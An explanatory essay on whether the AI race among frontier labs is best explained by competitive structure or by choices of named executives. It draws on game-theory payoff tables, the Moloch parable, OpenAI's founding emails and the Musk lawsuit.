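# Structure and agency in explanations of the AI race, and the blame placed on AI executives

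## What the dispute is about

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking his industry to slow how fast it makes its models more capable. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's chief rival, OpenAI, agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies came out for a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagship models earlier that month and had filed confidentially to go public, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

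Critics asked why the people in charge didn't slow down if they thought the work was going too fast. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that the companies already control their own research schedules and release calendars. Both had paused parts of their work that summer, but neither had yet named a model that it would hold back under Amodei's plan. Vance, the US vice president, put it more bluntly, saying "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" in remarks quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

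Amodei's essay offers a reply of sorts by proposing three steps. Anthropic committed to taking only one on its own, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two also require action by rival companies and foreign governments. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, took this as an acknowledgment that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition.

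This exchange reflects a disagreement about how to explain the AI race. Some describe the race as a trap that would catch anyone who ran the companies. Others say that particular founders and executives chose to speed it up, and that calling it a trap excuses them.

### The companies and their leaders

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which Altman leads, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was started in 2021 by people whoQuit OpenAI (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, runs xAI, recently renamed SpaceXAI. The labs' leading figures have been colleagues as well as competitors. Chinese firms compete with all four labs.

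Race dynamics are the pressure on each lab to move faster or take less care because its rivals might do the same. A lab can feel this pressure even when its rivals are being careful, if it cannot tell that they are.

### Structure and agency

Suppose that every shop on a high street opens on Sundays, though most of the shopkeepers would rather be at home. One explanation for why the baker opens is that if she closed, her customers would go to the other baker and some would never come back. On this account, anyone else running her shop would open on Sundays too. This is a structural explanation, meaning one that appeals to incentives, rules and positions that would affect anyone in the same role.

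Someone who has lived on the street longer may say instead that the baker was the first to open on Sundays. She wanted the money for a second shop, and she talked the council into dropping the old closing rule. This is an agency explanation, which explains events by the beliefs, aims and decisions of particular people.

Both answers can be true of the same street. The first baker's ambition explains how Sunday opening began, and competition from the other baker explains why it persists. Replacing the first baker today would change nothing. If she had been replaced ten years ago, the street might still be quiet on Sundays, or the butcher might have started opening a month later. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing something about the butcher.

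The closing rule complicates matters further because the baker helped create the incentives that now constrain her. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, makes a similar charge against OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that, while lab leaders were publicly asking for restraint, Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. If Bores is right, a lab worked to preserve some of the pressure that labs face, and "the incentives made them do it" is at best a partial explanation.

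### Collective-action traps and Moloch

Structural explanations of the AI race usually describe a collective-action trap, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The most popular statement of the idea is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which illustrates it with a lake.

A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together their waste wipes out everyone's profit. If every owner runs a filter that costs $300 a month, the pollution stops and each earns $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999, since only his own waste now fouls the water, and everyone else drops to $699. Other owners start to follow him. By the time four hundred filters are off, Steve earns $600,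 less than he made when everyone filtered, and the owners who still run their filters earn $300. Nobody wanted this outcome, but each owner makes more by switching his filter off, because it costs him $300 and saves him only $1, however many of his neighbours run theirs.

According to the Bible, worshippers sacrificed children to the ancient god Moloch. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch stands for the machinery of modern civilization. He asks who keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it, and answers "Moloch" because nobody does. In the dispute over AI, the word now means competition that drives everyone to results they don't want. Liv Boeree, a former poker professional who has done much to spread the term, called it "the God of unhealthy competition" on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

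In the AI race, a year of extra safety testing corresponds to the filter in the lake example. A lab might gladly spend the year on testing if its rivals did the same. If it does so alone, it may lose customers, investors and staff to them, and a rival releases the dangerous model at about the same time anyway. The same argument can be made about countries. "We can't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that September, "because the Chinese won't pause."

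How strongly such a trap binds depends on details that the parable stipulates, such as the number of players. Suppose the lake had three farms, each polluting it a third as much as the whole thousand did, and Alexander's other figures stayed the same. Each farm would lose about $333 a month to its own waste, so the $300 filter would pay for itself whatever the neighbours did, and there would be no trap. The AI frontier looks more like three farms than a thousand, which weakens the case for a trap. But a catastrophe would harm everybody, while the profits of arriving first would go to one firm, and that gap between private gain and shared harm is what makes such traps hold.

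The intensity of the competition also matters. Alexander himself describes some contests as so fierce that anyone who keeps a value that puts them at a disadvantage is eliminated. He separates these from milder contests, such as those among universities or members of Congress, which lead to waste and stagnation but which the players survive. A lab head has almost no room to choose in the fierce kind of contest but has some in the milder kind, where the structural explanation describes a temptation more than a compulsion.

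Motives also matter. The blog Nintil replied to Alexander that he appears to assume people are 100% selfish, and that his pessimism is much weaker if they are only 95% selfish. Amodei has a more specific hope, a "race to the top", and Amodei (2026), in his November follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way it works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. If that is right, one lab can change the others' incentives without waiting for an agreement. He concedes, though, that the method works best for a lab that is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

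### Three questions in one

People who argue about the AI race mix up three questions: what caused it, who is to blame for it, and whom a campaign against it should target.

What caused the race is a historical question, and answering it requires judging what would have happened if somebody had decided otherwise. Blame depends on what a person knew at the time, which alternatives were open, and what the person would have had to give up to take them. The choice of a target depends on who can change something now and who is likely to give way under pressure, and a campaigner can often make that choice without knowing how the race began.

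A person can be to blame for an act even if someone else would have done it in his place. Suppose a crowd is looting an electronics shop and a man walks out with a television. If he had stayed home, someone else would have taken it and the owner would have lost just as much, but he is still a thief. People who defend a lab executive on the ground that a rival would have built the same system are using what philosophers call a replacement argument, the claim that an act does no extra harm because someone else would have done the same or worse. As the looter's case shows, that is not enough for an excuse. An executive may have a further defense, such as that the rival would have been more reckless, but then his excuse depends on that further claim, and he has to show that it is true.

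Suppose a new manager at a chemical plant learns that it has been leaking solvent into the river for years. Her predecessor, who ordered the leak and has since retired, deserves the blame but can no longer stop it. The new manager had no part in the leak, but people downstream should still write to her because she can close the valve.

So a protester can consistently think of Altman and Amodei as ordinary men in an impossible position and still demonstrate outside their offices. A historian can likewise conclude that one man's decision set off the race and that only Congress can now end it.

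*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a column by the media and politics scholar Dave Karpf, separates the questions more than most writing on the subject does. On causes, Karpf largely accepts the explanation based on incentives, in which money shapes how technologies develop, and a few unregulated firms racing for market share and investment will produce the worst outcomes. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but still faults him because his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and has not led him to delay Anthropic's share sale. For a remedy, Karpf looks to government, arguing that banks tolerate close supervision because the law requires it, and that without such a requirement the AI companies will capture whoever monitors them.

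Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) is closer to the usual pattern. The editorial asks why safety has come second to speed if the people nearest the technology think the dangers even remotely plausible, which sounds like an accusation. Two paragraphs later it seems to defend them, describing an arms race in which "no participant wants to be the first to slow down". A reader could conclude that the executives are hypocrites or that anybody would have done as they did. The editorial's demand for enforceable rules follows from either reading, which may be why it doesn't choose between them.

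### Who tends to hold which view

The executives cite structural pressures to explain why they race, but cite agency to explain why it is good that they in particular are racing. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. In the same essay he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap"; Quartz remarked that the essay also reads as a positioning statement from a man who runs a frontier lab. By November he was writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". These views are compatible if powerful AI is certain to arrive but people can still influence how it does. Critics reply that this distinction is convenient for the person drawing it. Not all the industry's leaders claim to be helpless, however. Huamani reported that some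 bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Safety researchers, many of whom met the idea of Moloch on the online forums where their field grew up, often turn first to structural explanations, but they disagree about blame. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. But Axios also quoted him as believing that Anthropic "is trying its best". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, argues that Anthropic's decision to race induces others to race, so one lab's choice becomes part of the structure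 the next lab faces.

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they look for the remedy in a rule or a price, with little regard for the character of whoever causes the harm. Campaigners have practical reasons to focus on individuals, whatever they believe about causes. They can name chief executives, protest outside their homes and threaten their reputations, which they can't do to an incentive.

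Critics on the left often use both explanations at once. They treat the profit motive as the structure but don't see the people who profit from it as its victims. Karpf comes close to this position. Some conservatives are also suspicious of the executives. In an editorial that The Week excerpted, the conservative magazine *National Review* was sceptical of their change of heart because Amodei and Altman already lead the industry and would gain if government rules entrenched their position.

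## The case that the race binds whoever is in charge

People who explain the race by its structure claim that even a worried and decent person running a frontier lab would race. Their explanation does not depend on anyone at the labs being greedy or careless, so they can grant that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all worry about the technology, and that each would rather go slowly if the others did.

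David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave roughly this account to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he described the chief executives as scared of what they are a few years from building and desperate for something to "step in and defuse the race". He said they generally believe nothing can, which he called a mistake. Besides the pressure of the race, he mentioned the desire to make "tons of money" and, in some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

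### Two labs and one table

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to show why decent people would race. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Here, two labs can each race or restrain themselves by testing longer and releasing later. The numbers below score each outcome for both labs, with Lab A's score first. Higher is better.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
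|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The head of Lab A doesn't know what Lab B will do, so she works through both cases. If B restrains itself, she gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by racing, because she then has the lead to herself. If B races, she gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining herself, because B then takes her customers and releases a risky model anyway. Racing is one point better in both cases, so she races. The head of Lab B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both labs get 1 when they could each have had 3 by restraining themselves.

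Trust does not remove the incentive to race. If A's head thinks that B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to her, while racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is worth one point more even if she is certain that B will keep its word, so a friendly phone call between the two chief executives does not change the better choice for either of them.

A fine changes what both labs do, even with the same two people in charge. Suppose a regulator takes two points from any lab that races. Against a restrained rival, a lab then gets 2 points for racing and 3 for restraint. Against a racing rival, it gets −1 for racing and 0 for restraint. Restraint is better in both cases, so both labs choose it.

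### More teams, and what they know

The table has only two players and two moves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which any number of teams decide how much safety to give up for speed.

The model gives each team a random level of skill between 0 and µ, and each team picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a skill of 0.7 that takes every precaution (s = 1) scores −0.3, so it loses to a team with a skill of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores −0.2. The less skilled team's AI then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

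Every team values a working AI of its own at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When no team knows how skilled any team is, itself included, a team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with µ, because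 cutting safety helps little when skill decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
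| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk of disaster in every row, a result the three call surprising. The reason is easiest to see when everyone knows everything. The most skilled team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because if it took more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a team that is 0.1 ahead has a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster, while a team that is a full point ahead takes every precaution.

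More teams do not always make the race more dangerous. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The model appeals to people who hold the structural view because it doesn't describe the character of whoever runs a team. But its results depend heavily on the enmity between teams, which is partly a matter of what their leaders think of one another. A lab head who thinks of his rivals as villains brings more enmity to the race than one who thinks of them as competent people in the same business. When two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, halving the enmity in the model cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

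The model also assumes that safety measures only hold a team back. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. If so, even teams that cut corners would keep some safety measures.

### Why companies underspend on safety

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, attribute this mostly to regulators, courts and customers, who make it expensive to sell an unsafe drug (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019).

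They expect those pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a neural network, and the company that trained it may not understand it much better. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. If a court buys a biased program for deciding who gets bail, for example, the defendants suffer. And since a company can't pay out more than it has, it has little reason to worry about damage from a catastrophe beyond that amount.

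Competition then reduces whatever safety spending is left. If second place is worth much less than first, a dollar spent on speed does more for the company than a dollar spent on testing. When one lab cuts safety spending, its rivals can expect to place lower in the race, so they cut too. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worth the effort. The winner might even release a system it considers worse than no system, because it would like a rival's release even less.

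They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains when everyone cooperates, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains from cheating, and heavy losses when everyone cheats. Trust makes no difference in the table above, but it starts to matter once the payoffs improve enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is the best choice if the other side is likely enough to restrain itself too. They add that one-round games make the outlook seem too bleak. Labs deal with each other repeatedly, so a lab that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate.

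### The steep slope

The word "structural" entered discussions of AI risk largely as a criticism of how people classified the dangers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that analysts divided them into misuse and accidents, and so looked only at the final cause, either the malicious user or the system that failed. A structural perspective starts from the assumption that, in many situations, changing one person's behavior would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

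One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. If Uber had replaced the engineers, the next team would have had the same worries.

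However, part of the pressure on the engineers in this example came from a decision that the chief executive had yet to make, and the chief executive could have told them to put safety ahead of a smooth ride. The structure the engineers worked within was therefore partly the chief executive's choice. Much of the dispute over the AI race is about whether the head of a lab is more like the engineers or the chief executive.

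Some people also hear a judgment about blame in the word "structural." In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that calling something an accident sounds to him like blaming someone, as people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, while calling it structural suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument doesn't depend on that implication, because they ask only which change would reduce the risk.

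### How a cautious leader loses the job

Unlike these arguments, the selection claim doesn't require a leader who weighs the options and decides to race. A frontier lab needs far more money and computing power than it can supply itself, so it depends on investors and cloud companies. If its head holds a model back for a year, the investors can put their next billion into a rival. Researchers who want to work on the best systems follow the computing power, and customers buy whichever model works best that month. The board may then replace the head with someone who moves faster. If it doesn't, the lab falls behind and is no longer a frontier lab. In both cases, the people left running frontier labs are people who race, even if none of them ever compared payoffs.

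People who make this argument often point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. But the board had accused him of a lack of candor, not of moving too fast. The episode shows that staff and investors could overrule a board, but not that they punish caution.

If the selection claim is right, the ambition of the people who run the labs does not by itself show that ambition drives the race, though critics cite it as evidence. A process that removes unambitious leaders would produce the same set of people.

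The claim is hard to test on the labs that survive, since any lab that races will seem to confirm it. Better evidence would be whether a lab loses money, staff and customers after it slows down, and it may not lose all three. Customers will pay for reliability they can see, so precautions mainly hurt a lab commercially when customers can't see them. Staff don't always prefer the faster company either. Askell and colleagues note that employees at technology firms have shown they care about the social effects of what they build, and Amodei says some recruits picked Anthropic for its responsible practices. Anthropic's record can be read either way. It has stayed at the frontier with a reputation for caution, but in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short.

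In a political-economic version of the argument, the labs race because their investors require a return and will move their money or replace the managers if they don't get one. Like the game-theoretic version, this one predicts that the next chief executive would race too. But it explains the payoffs by who owns the labs, which a legislature could change.

### Do people in the same position act alike?

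If the position matters more than the person, leaders with different temperaments should talk and act in similar ways. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked for this pattern in two essays from the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long and reads like prophecy, while Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is ten times as long and full of hedges.

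Barkett, of Columbia University, read the essays closely and found four moves in both. Both writers say they aren't prophets and then make enormous predictions. Both present powerful AI as the next step in history, as when Altman sums up years of funding decisions and competing research programs in the words "deep learning worked". Both admit risks but don't change their forecasts because of them. And both describe a future that depends on companies like theirs without presenting their own companies as businesses. Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from the two companies' position.

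Two essays are not much evidence for that conclusion. Their writers once worked together at OpenAI, and that shared background may be why the essays sound alike. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, and has no comparable company without the pattern to compare with these two. Altman's essay also contains little evidence of the first move, only one sentence conceding that the story won't be entirely positive.

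Both essays also present powerful AI as inevitable. Neither claims that the race forces anyone to act, and neither mentions a competitor. Barkett thinks the two men make powerful AI seem inevitable by the way they describe decisions that could have gone otherwise. A critic of the executives could cite the paper as easily as a defender.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) of SBS Swiss Business School used public documents and press reports to study the conduct of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong sorted the evidence under five headings, including the competitive pressure on each company and whether its ethics staff could influence a release. All four companies had published principles and set up some form of oversight. In Frimpong's reading, the people responsible for that oversight could give advice but could seldom change a major decision when the company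 was in a hurry. Because none of the companies openly rejected ethics, Frimpong blames deadlines, incentives and scattered authority.

The study's design can't show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose only companies that were under heavy competitive pressure and had already faced public controversies over ethics, so there is no company under light pressure for comparison. Frimpong also did all the coding alone, from public sources, without interviews or internal records. The timing of the Google case is also awkward, because it relies on the dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both left by early 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. At Microsoft, Frimpong found little visible conflict but still counted the company as exposed to the same danger. Frimpong also acknowledges that some organizations keep strong ethical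 oversight under pressure, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition binds everyone.

### Changing the rules

If the structural view is right, blame can only change who is in charge. Shareholders can sack a chief executive and protesters can shame one into resigning, but the successor will face the same payoffs. The two-point fine changed both labs' behavior without changing anyone's character. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that when a situation pushes people towards risk, changing everyone's behavior in a coordinated way is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one.

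The models suggest where to start. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge, reduce enmity through joint projects, and steer research towards methods in which cutting corners gains little. Krueger would target computer chips and energy for data centers, because nobody can sustain the current pace without them.

Askell and colleagues see some promise in letting an industry police itself if a regulator backs it up. They note that in the United States, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program has a weaker reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants. They suggest that the nuclear scheme may do better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. But no regulator has that kind of authority over countries, and AI companies can move from one country to another.

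Experts seem to think measures like these will reduce the pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe risk. The panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if nothing changed. With practical safeguards in place, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 10% or below, and only five risks stayed above that level.

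These figures are pooled opinions, not measured frequencies. The panel ranked the race among the gravest dangers, but it also gave AI developers, along with governments and other rule-makers, the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. The experts evidently still expect the labs to do something about the race.

### Where the payoffs come from

Critics reply that the models assume the payoffs they are meant to explain. Racing wins in the table because a lone racer gets 4. If that number were 2, racing would no longer be the best choice when the rival held back. The 4 reflects the profit and power of coming first, but also how much the head of the lab wants them and how little he minds the danger. Someone who believed that a rushed model had a one in ten chance of killing everyone might give racing alone a much lower score. Because the models take the executives' ambitions as an input,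 they can't be used to show that those ambitions made no difference.

Askell and colleagues concede part of this. They assume that companies benefit from moving first, while acknowledging that those that enter a market late often do better. They also treat companies as interested only in profit, though they don't believe this is true, and warn that treating them this way "can be self-fulfilling". A lab head who comes to believe that rivals care only about profit has another reason to race them.

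Defenders of the structural view can answer that the exact numbers don't matter. The dilemma holds whenever each company prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and mutual racing to being the only one to hold back. To choose restraint, a new chief executive would have to fear the technology enough to reverse those preferences, and would then have to keep investors and staff who still held them. It also makes no difference today who created the payoffs, as with the baker and the closing rule.

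That answer works better for the present than for the past. If a few people's decisions made the prize so large, or led the labs to see each other as enemies, the race may well bind their successors, but it doesn't follow that it bound the people who made those decisions.

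## The case that named people chose to race

Game-theoretic models start with the players already in the race, but people who hold the agency view ask how those players got there. Each frontier lab exists because somebody decided to found it, and OpenAI's founders wrote down their reasons.

### An email about Google

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would pay its researchers like startup employees while a nonprofit held the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

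*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own blog. By June 2015, Altman was describing the mission as creating "the first general AI", with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of Altman's proposals, including holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was running.

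The founders were soon competing hard. That November Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on his staff, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk warned that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

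Critics object to the step from "nobody can stop AI" to "we should build it first". Even if somebody was certain to build powerful AI eventually, it was still undecided how many companies would try and how fast they would work. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team without competitors has no reason to give up any safety. A second lab that hires from the same small pool of researchers and wants to build powerful AI first creates the competition that its founders call inevitable.

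OpenAI's founders answered that a world with one leading lab might be worse. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk's colleagues wrote that he feared Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans across all mental work). Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped OpenAI would be a neutral group that collaborated widely. They may have been right that two labs were safer than one, but this reasoning means they compared a race with a monopoly and preferred the race, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had no choice.

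In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the published emails, warned Musk that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, mainly because of its plan to publish its research. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI came closer, and Musk wrote "Yup".

Ten years later Musk used Altman's argument to explain his own return to the race. In remarks quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He could be a spectator or a participant, and he preferred to participate. In 2015 the argument was that Google's lab could not be stopped. By 2025 it also applied to OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found. Each founder who joins because they think the race is inevitable gives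 the next one more reason to think so. The journalist Karen Hao makes a broader historical case against inevitability.

### What the court decided

Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Altman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a business, according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo the company's for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

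The jurors found the claims late and, under the verdict form, had to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* describes antitrust claims and counterclaims that were still before the court in August, while a mediator tried to settle everything. Musk had said he would appeal but had not yet filed a formal notice.

The trial therefore didn't settle whether the founders were to blame for anything. In its defense, OpenAI argued through its lawyers that it had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported. The founders had chosen to compete with Google in 2015, and by the time of the restructuring they were citing that competition as a reason they had to change the company. A structural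 explanation fits the restructuring much better than it fits the original choice to compete.

### A table in which trust matters

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both labs would rather race alone than restrain themselves together. Suppose instead that they prefer shared restraint, because a rushed system could ruin the winner along with everybody else. The table then becomes an assurance game:

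| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A's head now gets 4 points by also holding back and only 3 by racing. If B races, she still does better by racing, which gets her 1 point instead of 0. So her best choice depends on what she expects B to do.

Let p be the probability she assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint is worth 4p to her, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2p + 1, or p is greater than one half. If she thinks B is 60% likely to hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 points and racing 2.2. At 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8.

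The threshold depends on the payoffs. If g is the advantage of shared restraint over racing alone, and c is what she loses by holding back alone instead of racing too, restraint is the better choice when p is greater than c/(c + g). Both g and c are 1 in the table, so the threshold is one half. If c were 3, she would have to think her rival was more than 75% likely to hold back.

This game has two stable outcomes. If both labs restrain themselves, neither gains by racing, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone. The same two people, facing the same payoffs, could end up in either outcome.

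What the heads of the labs say about each other therefore matters. Suppose the heads of labs A and B each think the other is 60% likely to hold back, and then A's head announces that rivals will never stop. B's head can infer that A is preparing to race, since anyone who believed the announcement would. If she now thinks A is only 40% likely to hold back, racing becomes her better choice. A's head then sees B speed up and concludes that he was right. He may have been sincere, but his announcement helped cause the race.

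This criticism fails if the prisoner's dilemma is the better description, because trust makes no difference in that game. Altman's agreement with Amodei in September 2026 would then have given neither company more reason to slow down, whereas in an assurance game it should have made restraint less risky for both.

### Talk of a race with China

Lab leaders have often described the race as one between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Amodei as writing that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". It also quotes Anthropic's prediction to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". OpenAI wrote on its website, in response to Musk's lawsuit, that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in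 AI". The company has also cited competition with China to argue against particular regulations, including some on copyright.

These statements affect different numbers in the table. If someone claims that China will never stop, p falls. A claim that the winner's lead will be permanent raises the payoff everyone expects from racing alone, and a large enough increase turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

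Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carries risks of its own, whether or not anyone is racing yet. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh described the US-China race to AGI as largely a Western story. He found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investments showed a national drive to reach AGI first. The story creates mistrust between countries that need to cooperate.

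His claim is narrower than it may sound. He accepts that whoever leads in AI might at some point be able to make the lead permanent, and he doesn't claim that Chinese companies lack ambition. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret program or a change of policy since 2025.

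Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the fullest argument that a race of this kind could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their subject is countries, usually the United States, not companies. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which shared restraint scores 3, racing alone 4, racing together 2, and holding back alone 0. They then change three of the numbers:

- Racing together falls from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leaves less time for safety research.
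- Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because being first may not allow a country to dominate the others. Rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centers.
- Shared restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would reduce the dangers.

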